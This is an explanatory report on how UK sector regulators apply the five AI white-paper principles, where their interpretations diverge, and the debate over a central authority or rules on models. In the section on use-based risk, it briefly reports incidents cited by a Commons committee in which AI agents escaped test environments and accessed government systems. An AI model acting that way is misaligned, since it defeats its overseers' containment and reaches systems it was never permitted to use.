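# How Financial, Medical, Competition and Data Regulators Interpret Common AI Principles, and Where They Diverge

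## The five principles and the regulators who apply them

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI) and no regulator devoted to it. Existing regulators of finance, medicine, competition, personal data and other areas oversee AI within their remits. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a UK government white paper (a formal policy statement presented to Parliament), set out five common principles for these regulators. Each regulator interprets the principles for its own field and under its own statutes. The European Union instead has a horizontal law, the AI Act, which applies to AI across all sectors.

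The British design is based on the observation that the same technology carries very different risks in different uses. In the white paper's example, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothing shop needs lighter regulation than similar software used in medical diagnosis. The drawback is that several regulators can have authority over one system. A bank that uses AI to answer customers and set their loan terms deals with a financial regulator, a data regulator and possibly a competition authority, and each may interpret "fairness" differently.

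### The five principles

The list builds on the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. In plain words:

- Safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work reliably and resist attack throughout its life, and the people responsible for it should keep looking for risks and managing them.
- Transparency and explainability: the people concerned should know how, when and why an organisation uses AI, and should be able to understand how the system reaches its decisions, to a degree that suits the risk.
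- Fairness: a system should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the AI they supply or use, and it should be clear who answers for what at each stage from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

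These definitions are deliberately loose. Fairness alone covers discrimination, data protection and competition law, and the government left regulators to publish their own descriptions of it. What counts as explainable depends on the audience. An engineer testing a self-driving car needs to know how the system decides, a passenger needs to know enough to use the car safely, and a regulator investigating a crash needs to know enough to assign responsibility. The principles can also conflict. For instance, a company may need to collect sensitive data about its customers to check whether an algorithm treats ethnic groups fairly. The government expected regulators to use their own judgement to settle such conflicts.

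### Their legal force

The principles are not law. The UK government's initial guidance for regulators, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), describes them as voluntary, leaves their use to each regulator's discretion and says they do not supersede existing legislation. A regulator can act against a company only for breaching a statute or rule that the regulator already enforces, so the principles matter to the extent that they change how regulators interpret that law and which problems they pursue first.

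The white paper gave members of the public no new rights or routes to redress. If an AI system rejects someone's loan application, they cannot bring a claim under the "contestability and redress" principle. They have to rely on data protection law, the Equality Act 2010 if they suspect discrimination, or a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

Some regulators told the government that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. In the white paper, the government expected to later require regulators to have "due regard" to them, but Parliament has not enacted this duty. Under the 2024 guidance, a regulator may decide that a principle has little relevance to its field, or keep using rules that do not mention AI if it is satisfied that those rules cover the risks.

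The government that took office in July 2024 kept this arrangement. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by regulators who know their sectors, according to the debate record on Parallel Parliament (2026). Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that a government spokesperson warned in September against assuming this would always be enough, though the government did not introduce an AI bill alongside the warning. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that by 2 December the government wanted international agreement on safeguards before any dedicated domestic law.

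### From principle to guidance

Firms usually work from guidance, a regulator's published account of how it reads the law, rather than from the white paper itself. Guidance does not create new law, but a firm that ignores it risks the regulator enforcing the law as the guidance describes it.

The UK government consulted on the white paper for 12 weeks and replied on 6 February 2024 with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The response left the five principles unchanged and outside statute. It also promised a review of gaps in regulators' powers and £10 million to build their expertise.

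The initial guidance for regulators came out on the same day. It consists largely of questions, such as how regulators would describe a fair outcome of AI use in their field, and suggestions, such as technical standards they might cite. Where remits overlap, it suggests that regulators look for a common definition of each principle or else explain how and why their definitions differ. The UK government planned a more detailed second phase by summer 2024 and a third phase on joint guidance across remits.

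The UK government published letters in which ministers asked a first group of regulators, including those for healthcare, finance, education and human rights, to each publish a strategic update by 30 April 2024. Each update was to cover the regulator's steps in line with the white paper, the AI risks in its sector, the skills it had and those it needed, and its plans for the next 12 months.

The UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) contains thirteen updates. They come from the Bank of England and the financial conduct, medicines, competition, data and communications regulators, and from the bodies responsible for equality, workplace safety, legal services, nuclear safety, energy, schools and examinations. The two financial responses were published together on 22 April, according to the legal site JD Supra. Together, the updates are the closest thing to a common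 record of how British regulators first took up the principles. They describe plans and existing powers but place no new obligations on firms.

A second round followed in 2026, with a different emphasis. On 28 January ministers wrote to 19 regulators, asking for plans by May to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", followed by annual reports (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, written answer to Parliament). In its template letter, the UK government also asked for adequate guidance on how existing rules apply to AI. Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods replied to the Chancellor and the other ministers on 1 April for the Bank of England and its supervisory arm (Breeden and Woods, 2026). The data regulator replied on 29 May (summarised in ICO, 2026).

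*AI regulation in the UK*, a survey of the regulators by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes a shift since 2023 from enforcement towards promotion. In this account, the white paper envisaged regulators using their powers against AI risks, while the Labour government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 encouraged them to promote innovation. The wording of the 2026 letters fits that interpretation, although the change in ministers' emphasis did not reduce the regulators' statutory powers.

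### What each regulator protects, and whom it can reach

Much of the divergence between regulators comes from differences in their legal powers. A regulator's remit is the set of matters the law empowers it to deal with. Its perimeter is the legal boundary that determines which activities, products and firms it regulates.

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to secure appropriate protection for consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote effective competition in consumers' interests. The FCA regulates the firms it authorises, such as banks, insurers, lenders and advisers. It also regulates the people who run them, because the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally answerable for parts of the business. It can impose fines with no statutory limit, ban individuals, order compensation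 and withdraw a firm's permission to trade. The FCA has ruled out special rules for AI, and Bird & Bird found no FCA enforcement action over AI up to the time of the survey.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, works under the same Act as the FCA, but its role is to promote the safety and soundness of banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and large investment firms, and to protect insurance policyholders. Large banks answer to both regulators. The PRA is concerned with whether a faulty model could threaten a bank's finances, and the FCA with whether it causes the bank to mistreat customers. The PRA's sanctions resemble the FCA's. Neither regulator supervises a technology company merely because banks buy from it, but the Treasury can designate a supplier on which the financial system depends as a "critical third party", which gives the financial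 regulators direct powers over the services it provides to financial firms.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) protects patients from unsafe or ineffective medicines and devices. The main law it applies to AI is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment is very likely to count as a medical device, and must meet the regulations before it goes on the market. The regulations don't cover a general chatbot with no medical purpose, even if people ask it about their symptoms. The MHRA regulates manufacturers, importers and distributors. A hospital that uses a device is accountable for its care mainly to other bodies, in England the Care Quality Commission. The MHRA can demand information, suspend sales, order a recall and prosecute, and a conviction can lead to a fine or prison.

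The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. It also enforces consumer law, which prohibits misleading practices and unfair contract terms. It covers businesses in any sector, including AI companies and foreign firms whose conduct affects British markets. It can block or unwind mergers and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Since April 2025 it has been able to impose fines of that size for breaches of consumer law without going to court. However, it can examine a deal in depth only if the deal meets the legal tests for a merger. Bird & Bird counted five CMA investigations into partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers since December 2023. In four, including Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, the CMA concluded that it had no jurisdiction to go further. The fifth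 was Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI, which involved a transfer of staff and know-how. The CMA had jurisdiction over that deal and cleared it.

The data protection regulator has formally been the Information Commission since 30 September 2026, but it is still commonly known by its old initials, ICO. It protects people's personal data under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018. It covers organisations in any sector that handle personal data, such as banks, hospitals, shops and AI companies, including some abroad. The heaviest duties fall on a "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. A "processor", which handles data on a controller's instructions, has lighter duties. When the ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools, it found several that wrongly called themselves processors. The ICO can order an organisation to stop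 using data and can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enters the comparison because it enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers some AI chatbots.

These regulators also differ in when they check AI systems. In February 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) that most British regimes check an AI system's compliance after its release. Medical devices are the clearest exception, since the maker has to show that a device meets the rules before selling it.

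### Models, providers and deployers

A general-purpose model is an AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. British government papers often call it a foundation model. A provider is a company that develops a model and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank, hospital or shop, that uses an AI system. One company can be both. OpenAI is a provider when a bank pays to build on its model, and a deployer when it offers ChatGPT to the public. The government's term "developer" is broader than "provider" because it includes firms that only adapt or combine other companies' models.

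The FCA, the PRA and the MHRA are vertical regulators, each confined to one sector, while the CMA and the ICO work across the economy. The UK government acknowledged in its 2024 guidance that some vertical regulators may be able to place legal responsibility only on deployers, and would have to influence developers by softer means. A provider could therefore sell one model to a bank, a clinic and a shop and answer directly only to the CMA and the ICO.

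### Four kinds of divergence

The UK government wrote in its white paper that some variation between regulators "is to be expected and encouraged", but it promised to look for inconsistencies that held back innovation. Whether a divergence does harm depends on its kind, and four terms distinguish the kinds. The white paper's fictional company AI Fairness Insurance Limited, which sets premiums with an algorithm, can illustrate three of these terms.

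A *difference* exists when two regulators ask for different things and a firm can do both. For example, the FCA expects the insurer's product to offer customers fair value, and the ICO expects the insurer to handle customers' personal data fairly and tell them how it does so. Most cases in which one regulator is stricter are also differences. If one wants a complaint answered within four weeks and another within eight, the insurer can answer within four.

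Two regulators' requirements *conflict* when a firm cannot meet both. For example, the insurer could not comply if one regulator ordered it to keep the data behind every quote for ten years, so that auditors could reconstruct the quote, and another ordered it to delete the same data after two years. The tension between fairness testing and protecting sensitive data is milder. It would become a conflict only if one regulator demanded a test that needed the data and another prohibited the insurer from holding it.

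*Duplication* occurs when two regulators ask a firm to show the same thing in different forms. The insurer might test its algorithm for bias once, then write up the results as a data protection impact assessment for the ICO and again in a different format for the FCA. Customers gain nothing from the second document. Before the white paper, industry told the government that the cost is hardest on small companies, which often cannot afford both compliance work and product development.

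A *gap* is a risk that a principle covers but that no regulator has the power, or has chosen, to address. Narayan gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights the example of chatbots that neither connect users nor search the live web. These could fall outside the Online Safety Act, which covers services where users interact with one another, search services and pornography sites. The minister thought the Act already covered most of the risk from chatbots, but the government was seeking powers to bring the rest within it. A regulator may also leave a gap when it has the power to act on a risk but decides that other work matters more.

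Gaps are the hardest of the four to find because no firm receives conflicting letters that would reveal them. In February 2024 the government promised to review the gaps in regulators' powers. Two years later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked Narayan whether an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation was complete. Narayan had not seen an analysis covering AI as a whole, and could not say whether regulators the department is not responsible for had reviewed their own gaps.

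## The case for letting each regulator interpret the principles

Since 2023, ministers from both main parties, regulators and many of the firms they regulate have defended the British arrangement. The UK government argued in its white paper that regulators are "best placed to conduct detailed risk analysis and enforcement activities" in their fields, and that a new cross-sector AI regulator "would introduce complexity and confusion". Its 2024 response listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the arrangement's supporters. Their support is weak evidence, since rules on the models themselves would apply mainly to these companies. In December 2026, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds again defended sector-based oversight, warning that extra rules could make it harder to use the American systems Britain depends on, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on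 Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

Supporters mainly argue that risk depends on how people use AI, that each regulator has different legal duties, that existing rules already apply, and that trying several approaches at once shows which ones work.

### Risk depends on use

A drug company might use a general-purpose model to draft an advert, and a hospital might use the same model to suggest a drug dose. A mistake in the advert might mislead customers, but the company can catch it before publication, whereas a wrong dose could kill a patient. The advert needs someone to check its claims, while the dosing tool needs clinical evidence, monitoring after release and a clinician to review each suggestion. A single set of controls for the model would either subject the advert to clinical testing or allow the dosing tool into hospitals with too few checks.

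The UK government applied this reasoning within sectors too. It declined to treat all AI in critical infrastructure as high risk, because some of it is used only to detect superficial scratches on machinery. Regulators had also told the government that a risk assessment should include the losses from not using AI, which can be large in heavy industry or healthcare. Someone who knows the field is more likely to estimate those losses correctly.

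However, some dangers arise before anyone has chosen a use for a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes this point, noting that the most capable models serve many purposes instead of one specific task. It cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. The ten gaps it identifies in British regulation include the lack of statutory powers to access models and to stop dangerous ones. A regulator that starts from how banks or hospitals use AI can offer little guidance on an agent that escapes during testing.

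The UK government accepted part of this objection in 2024, acknowledging that highly capable general-purpose systems challenge a context-based framework. It made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop these systems, with sector regulators still setting the rules for use. The government has not introduced those requirements, and Reynolds called mandatory independent checks before release "counter-productive". In October the AI minister was more open to new law, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". The argument from use is a good reason to regulate the advert and the dose differently, but it doesn't settle whether the model also needs its own rules.

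### Each regulator's duties come from statute

Because each regulator enforces its own statutes, identical guidance would misstate the law for some of them. For example, they could all state that an AI system is fair if it does not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex. That definition would omit the fair value that the FCA expects from financial products and the openness about personal data that the ICO expects, so a firm could follow it in good faith and still break the law.

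In its *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), which estimates the policy's costs and benefits, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gives the example of a supplier that seems to act against the fairness principle but breaks no existing law. The regulator could not act on the principle alone, but could use it to set priorities. Of two suspected breaches, it would first pursue the one that also departed from the principle.

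Different statutes do not explain every divergence, though. They can justify regulators reaching different conclusions about what a firm must do, but not requiring it to describe the same bias test in two formats. Statutes also leave room for interpretation. The UK government warned that some regulators might read their remits more broadly than intended to fill perceived gaps, adding to the confusion.

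The government's answer was joint guidance, which requires no change in the law. It gave the example of a fictional recruitment company that uses AI to shortlist candidates. The equality, data protection and employment agency regulators could together explain what the company should tell applicants, how it should check its suppliers and test for bias, and how applicants could challenge a decision. The company would then have one document to follow, though each regulator would still enforce its own statute.

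Parliament could also change the statutes. DSIT argued that it could do so quickly by international standards, which would allow the government to correct regulators' remits as problems appeared. Since then, however, even the "due regard" duty in DSIT's own plan has not become law.

### Existing rules already apply

A lender that uses AI to discriminate may breach the Equality Act whether or not an AI law exists. Product safety law already covers toys and medical devices that contain AI, so a separate AI law might require their makers to prove the same things twice.

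The best evidence for this argument comes from finance. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), drew on 140 written submissions and meetings with financial and technology firms, academics, consumer groups and regulators. He concluded that the overall framework "remains sound". Respondents wanted clarity on how to interpret the existing rules as they used more AI, rather than changes to the framework. No firm argued for changing the accountability model of the Senior Managers Regime, although many were considering how to keep complying as they automated more work. Mills attributed the framework's durability to its focus on outcomes. The Consumer Duty, for example, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whether a person or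 a program makes the decision.

This finding is useful evidence about finance, but it doesn't transfer easily to other sectors. When DSIT spoke to regulators for its assessment, it found that those in finance were already acting on AI risks, while some in other sectors lacked the skills or capacity to do so. Firms' satisfaction with the rules shows that the rules are workable, but it is weaker evidence that they protect customers.

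Mills also warned that if many banks rely on the same model, one faulty update could affect all of them at once, even if each had complied with its own obligations. Rules for individual firms may not cover this risk. He recommended more oversight of the financial system as a whole, as well as work on the FCA's perimeter.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, was much more critical of the law as a whole. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI and that people harmed by AI will fall into gaps where they cannot get redress. It also objected that large developers can pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm.

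Ministers could reply that gaps call for targeted fixes rather than a new layer of law. The UK government conceded in 2023 that it was "not yet clear" whether consumer law would give enough protection for products with AI built in. But someone has to find the gaps before they can be fixed, and Narayan had seen no overall analysis of them.

### What the alternatives would have cost

DSIT compared three options with doing nothing. The estimates cover ten years, in 2019 prices, and discount later costs.

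| Option | New legal duties | Compliance costs for business | Net cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Existing regulators follow voluntary principles | None | £107.4 million | £167.6 million |
| 2. Existing regulators must have due regard to the principles, with central support | On regulators | £201.9 million | £351.1 million |
| 3. A central AI regulator enforces requirements modelled on the draft EU AI Act | On businesses | £6,664 million | £7,510.1 million |

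DSIT preferred option 2. The present arrangement, with some central support but no duty, lies between the first two.

Most of the 33-fold difference in compliance costs between options 2 and 3 comes from two of DSIT's assumptions, so the table is a weaker argument against a central regulator than it first appears. DSIT set compliance costs under options 1 and 2 at 10% of the option 3 cost for each AI business, rather than measuring them. It also assumed that only 10% of the roughly 432,000 businesses that had adopted AI would act under option 2, compared with 40% under option 3.

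The estimates of benefits are even less complete. DSIT put a monetary value on only one benefit, the extra demand for AI products as public trust grew. It estimated this at £35.9 million under options 1 and 2, and £56.7 million under option 3. It put no value on the harm that regulation would prevent, although it judged that option 3 would benefit consumers most. DSIT acknowledged that the potential impacts "can not be accurately estimated at this stage". The figures therefore suggest that a central regulator would cost businesses more, but they cannot show that it would be worse value.

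DSIT's staffing assumptions are also in tension with the claim that existing regulators have the necessary expertise. For option 1, DSIT assumed that 61 regulators with an average of 300 staff would each expand by 0.2%, or 0.6 of a full-time post. For option 2, it assumed 0.9 of a post per regulator, plus 50 central staff.

*Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, which the government also commissioned, from Frontier Economics, estimated that a central AI regulator could cost the UK £3 billion more in lost AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 than changes to sector rules would. Frontier modelled how factors such as bans on certain systems, compliance costs and changes in consumer trust would affect AI businesses, which is a narrower question than whether society would be better off. DSIT used some of Frontier's data, so its estimate and Frontier's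 are not independent.

The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells objected that the white paper and the impact assessment "primarily amount to doing nothing". But DSIT expected that even voluntary principles would lead regulators to enforce existing law more actively, and that without them the regulators' approaches would diverge.

### Several approaches tried at once

When DSIT wrote its assessment, no country's AI framework was mature enough to have been evaluated. DSIT therefore favoured a "test and learn" approach. If one regulator relies on broad outcomes and another demands evidence before sale, a mistake by one affects only its own sector, and others can copy what works. According to *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an article in Internet Policy Review, the sector-led approach has already fostered several "contextually appropriate and novel governance initiatives".

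DSIT contrasted this flexibility with the EU's single law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the draft was not designed for such systems. DSIT thought the draft would be very hard to change. But EU legislators added rules for general-purpose models before adopting the Act in 2024, which shows that a single law can also adapt, at least while it is still a draft.

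Letting regulators experiment teaches little unless someone compares the results. DSIT proposed measures such as investment in small AI companies, the share of the public that feels positive about AI and the UK's place in an international index. Most of these describe the whole country and could not show whether the FCA's approach had worked better than the MHRA's. The two regulators also oversee such different products that a method could succeed in one field and fail in the other for reasons unrelated to its quality. Regulators can still borrow a useful idea without a controlled trial, and DSIT planned for central monitoring of how they applied the principles, but the argument for experimentation depends on how good that monitoring is.

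### Shared regulatory space

The idea of regulators as testing grounds also appears in American administrative law. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) examines areas where Congress gives several agencies overlapping powers or parts of one larger task. It avoids the usual word "redundancy" because agencies that seem to duplicate each other often bring different expertise and legal remedies.

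They identified five possible advantages of sharing authority: constructive competition between agencies, better expertise, a backup if one agency fails, room for compromise, and easier monitoring by politicians and the public. As an example of a backup, they imagined a Coast Guard inspection catching a safety violation after an offshore drilling regulator failed to enforce its standards. The five disadvantages were wasted effort within government, higher compliance costs for firms, agencies working at cross-purposes, harder monitoring, and drift that can end with no agency acting. Monitoring appears on both lists because rival agencies can expose each other's failures, but there are also more of them to watch.

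This theory only partly supports the British approach. The insurance works when two regulators can act on the same problem, as the FCA and the ICO can when a bank misuses customers' data, but not when no regulator covers the risk.

Freeman and Rossi give defenders a good argument against merging regulators. In 2002 Congress combined more than forty agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, but disputes over jurisdiction persisted. Government auditors found that the new arrangements for drug trafficking risked duplicated investigations and could endanger officers. A merger may move a disagreement inside a single agency without resolving it. Yet Freeman and Rossi recommended stronger coordination between agencies, including duties to consult, formal agreements and joint rules, rather than leaving them alone. Fifteen federal agencies were involved in American food safety, where the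 auditors found inconsistent oversight and ineffective coordination.

*When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of American agencies, cites research showing that agencies start most joint policymaking voluntarily. This gives some support to the British government's refusal to give powers to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the voluntary body through which the CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom coordinate. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warned that coordination required by statute may blur accountability and insulate agencies from the president unless the executive oversees it. Her argument concerns the American separation of powers, but a similar problem could arise in Britain if Parliament could not tell which regulator should answer for a joint decision.

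## The case for a common authority or for rules on the models

Critics of the British arrangement disagree about what it lacks. Some want a common authority above the regulators, to settle their disagreements or make sure they apply the principles. Others want legal duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models. Either could exist without the other. A common authority might make the FCA and the ICO agree on what a bank must tell customers about its chatbot, yet have no power over the company that supplied the model. Parliament could require that company to test its models and report the results, while the FCA and the ICO still disagreed about what the bank must tell customers.

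### A board that could direct the regulators

The most detailed plan for a common authority predates the five principles. It comes from *Digital regulation*, which the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published in December 2021. The committee welcomed the DRCF, then a year old, but doubted it could resolve conflicts between its members. It recommended that Parliament put the DRCF on a statutory footing, give it the power to direct its members and rename it the Digital Regulation Board. An independent chair would lead the board and answer to Parliament. The regulators would have duties to consult and cooperate with each other, and could share powers.

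The committee also wanted to admit other regulators with a large stake in digital matters. This is important for AI because neither the PRA nor the MHRA belongs to the DRCF, so a board of its four members could not settle a dispute about a medical device. The peers did not want to merge regulators and warned that none should become "unwieldy or unmanageable".

In one of their examples, one regulator might want a messaging service to encrypt everything to protect privacy, while another might want less encryption so that the service can detect child abuse. The proposed board could tell one of them to give way, but Stephen Almond of the ICO confirmed to the committee that the DRCF has no such power. However, witnesses mostly described conflicts that might arise, which is weaker evidence than cases of companies already facing conflicting demands from two regulators.

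In April 2021, according to the House of Lords Library, the DRCF's three original members suggested new duties to consult and cooperate. But the forum opposed an overarching body, telling peers that such a body would add another layer to coordinate and might duplicate scarce resources.

The government rejected the board in March 2022. It argued that a body with power over regulators might "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability", and that ministers and Parliament should settle trade-offs between remits. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation* (2022) records that Lord Parkinson, a culture minister, told peers that July that a statutory body would complicate a system that was already changing quickly, and that the forum could move faster without one. He preferred narrower legal changes, such as letting Ofcom share information with other regulators.

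The accountability argument is serious. The ICO has to apply data protection law, and a board could not lawfully tell it to ignore that law unless Parliament had authorised this. The board would therefore be useful mainly where regulators have discretion, such as in choosing between two reasonable interpretations of fairness. The argument about speed is less convincing. Informality helps a forum publish research quickly, but it does not help two regulators who cannot agree. Parliament is also slow to settle such disagreements. Almond told the committee that companies can introduce a new product in weeks or months, while legislation takes years to change.

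Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, described the forum in November 2026 as still voluntary and unable to direct its members.

### Where no regulator is in charge

A board that settles disputes would not help where there is no regulator to direct. Such gaps were a central concern of *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. The institute thought regulators in sectors such as finance and medicines could plausibly build the principles into their existing rules. But no specialist regulator has clear overall responsibility for AI in recruitment, benefits administration or much of retail.

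To test how well people would be protected, the institute asked the law firm AWO to analyse three hypothetical uses of AI. The table summarises AWO's ratings.

| | Managing workers' shifts | Analysing biometric data for a mortgage application | Advising benefit applicants through a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal requirements before use | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
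| Could the person discover and prove it? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Legal right to redress | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to use that right? | No | Yes | Yes |

The mortgage applicant is the best protected, because the FCA has strong powers over lenders and the Financial Ombudsman Service resolves complaints for free. The worker depends on the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which AWO thought lacked the powers, resources and information to enforce the law reliably. The worker would have to bring a civil claim for a breach of data protection law. Even the mortgage applicant would struggle to discover the harm, because the lender's algorithm is opaque.

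These ratings are lawyers' judgements about three hypothetical cases, so they cannot show how common such harm is. AWO assumed that Parliament would pass a data protection bill that later fell, although the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions in a similar way. Even without that bill, the same principle can be backed by a powerful regulator in one sector and by almost no one in another.

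Existing regulators also differ in their powers. Auditing an AI system may require access to its code and data, but the institute noted that some regulators, such as those in education, cannot compel the organisations they oversee to release particular data. It recommended that the government explore both a common set of powers for regulators and an AI ombudsman to help people with complaints. It also suggested a "backstop regulator" for areas that have none. These proposals address gaps, whereas the Lords committee's board would mainly address conflicts.

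### A duty to have regard

A more modest option is to leave the regulators in place but require them by law to consider the principles when they make decisions. The government planned such a "due regard" duty in 2023. Regulators under this duty could still decide that other considerations matter more.

Suppose the MHRA published guidance on diagnostic software without considering how patients could challenge a result. Under the duty, a patient group could ask a court to review the guidance, and the MHRA might have to reconsider it. If the MHRA had considered the point and given reasons for leaving it out, the court would rarely interfere. The duty would therefore discourage regulators from ignoring a principle but do little to stop them from interpreting it differently. The FCA and the ICO, for example, could both consider fairness carefully and still define it differently.

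The Ada Lovelace Institute supported a statutory duty, because regulators might otherwise have to set the principles aside whenever they seemed to clash with existing duties. But it warned that regulators could satisfy a duty alone with little evidence, perhaps just a statement that they had considered the principles. It wanted them to report progress to Parliament against set indicators and publish data that outsiders could use to check the results. That would improve on the 2024 updates, in which each regulator described its own plans, but it would not give any regulator new powers over companies.

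In *AI in Principle*, a law firm's commentary, Rundle and Paul (2024) read the government's February 2024 consultation response as a clear signal that it would not change the law at that stage.

### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It would have required ministers to create an AI Authority to ensure that regulators took account of AI and aligned their approaches, look for gaps in their responsibilities and coordinate a review of existing laws. The bill would also have put the five principles into statute for the first time.

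The authority proposed in the bill was closer to a supervisor of regulators than to the central regulator that DSIT costed in 2023. The FCA and the MHRA would have kept their roles. The bill left ministers to set up the authority through regulations and did not settle whether it could overrule a regulator that refused to align. Without that power, the authority might have become a better-staffed DRCF with a wider membership, though its duty to look for gaps would still have been valuable.

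The bill would also have required anyone training an AI system to give the authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property used, and required businesses that developed or used AI to appoint a responsible officer.

The House of Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. Lord Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025. The second version lapsed at the end of the parliamentary session, as bills of this kind do, before the next session opened in May 2026.

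### The Treasury Committee's challenge to the financial regulators

The defence of the British approach is strongest in finance, but MPs have criticised the regulators there too. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a risky "wait and see" approach. It also recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

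The replies came out on 16 April in the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026). *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that all three bodies rejected the "wait and see" label and emphasised that existing rules already apply to AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) gives a fuller summary. The Bank cited its 2023 principles on model risk, which cover any technology but include factors relevant to AI. It was also working on simulations of AI trading agents to understand when they might act alike and worsen a crisis. The FCA described its engagement with firms and a testing service that gives them data and computing power. The Treasury was gathering evidence on designation and expected to make its first decisions in 2026.

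These replies show that the regulators had been active, but firms also need to know what the rules require. When the FCA explained in 2024 how its framework applied to AI, Rundle and Paul complained that the explanation added little to their practical understanding and found its treatment of explainability underdeveloped. Their criticism is relevant evidence because they advise financial firms, though it predates the regulators' more recent work.

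Designation would cover only the services that a model provider sells to financial firms, so a hospital using the same model would gain no direct protection. That limit is an argument for regulating the models themselves.

### The argument for rules on the models

Supporters of rules on models start from the fact that a few companies train general-purpose models and thousands of other organisations build products on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that an error in the underlying model can affect every application built on it. If a model tends to miss the word "not" in long documents, a bank using it might misread a customer's instructions, and a clinic might record an allergy that the patient does not have. The FCA, the MHRA and the ICO could each investigate the product or organisation in its own remit without anyone asking the provider to correct the model.

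Deployers are also poorly placed to find such a flaw. A bank that rents access to a model can test its answers, but it usually cannot examine the training data or the model's internal workings. If the provider updates the model, the bank must repeat its tests. The institute worried that regulators, which mostly examine technology where it is used, would struggle to reach the companies best able to prevent harm. Responsibility would then fall on the deployer, and a small firm may be unable to shift it back to the provider by contract.

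Rules on the models could cost less overall. If 500 deployers each spent £20,000 detecting and working around the same flaw, they would spend £10 million in total. The provider might fix it once for much less, and the fix would also protect deployers that had not noticed the flaw. The provider can only do this for flaws in the model itself. If a clinic connects a sound model to an out-of-date list of medicines, the clinic has to fix the problem.

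Consumers who use a chatbot directly present a different problem, because there may be no regulated firm in between. Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, raised this in July 2026. He noted that more than a quarter of UK consumers trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for financial advice, often without realising that the protections around regulated advice do not apply (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). Mills thought Britain should consider whether to regulate such models, although he also found the existing framework for financial firms to be sound. The two views are compatible because a framework can work well for financial firms without covering people who get advice elsewhere.

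The proposals differ in how many models they would cover. In its first King's Speech, in July 2024, the Labour government promised to seek requirements for developers of "the most powerful" models, according to BusinessCloud. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted mandatory reporting by every foundation model developer that operates in the UK or sells to British organisations. The government's version targets dangers that grow with a model's abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. It might not protect a bank that relies on a cheaper, less capable model with an ordinary flaw.

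### Objections to regulating at source

Defenders of the sector approach reply that nobody can judge a model's risk before knowing whether it will draft adverts or suggest drug doses. A provider therefore cannot certify a model as safe for every purpose, and a law requiring this would either block useful products or encourage empty assurances.

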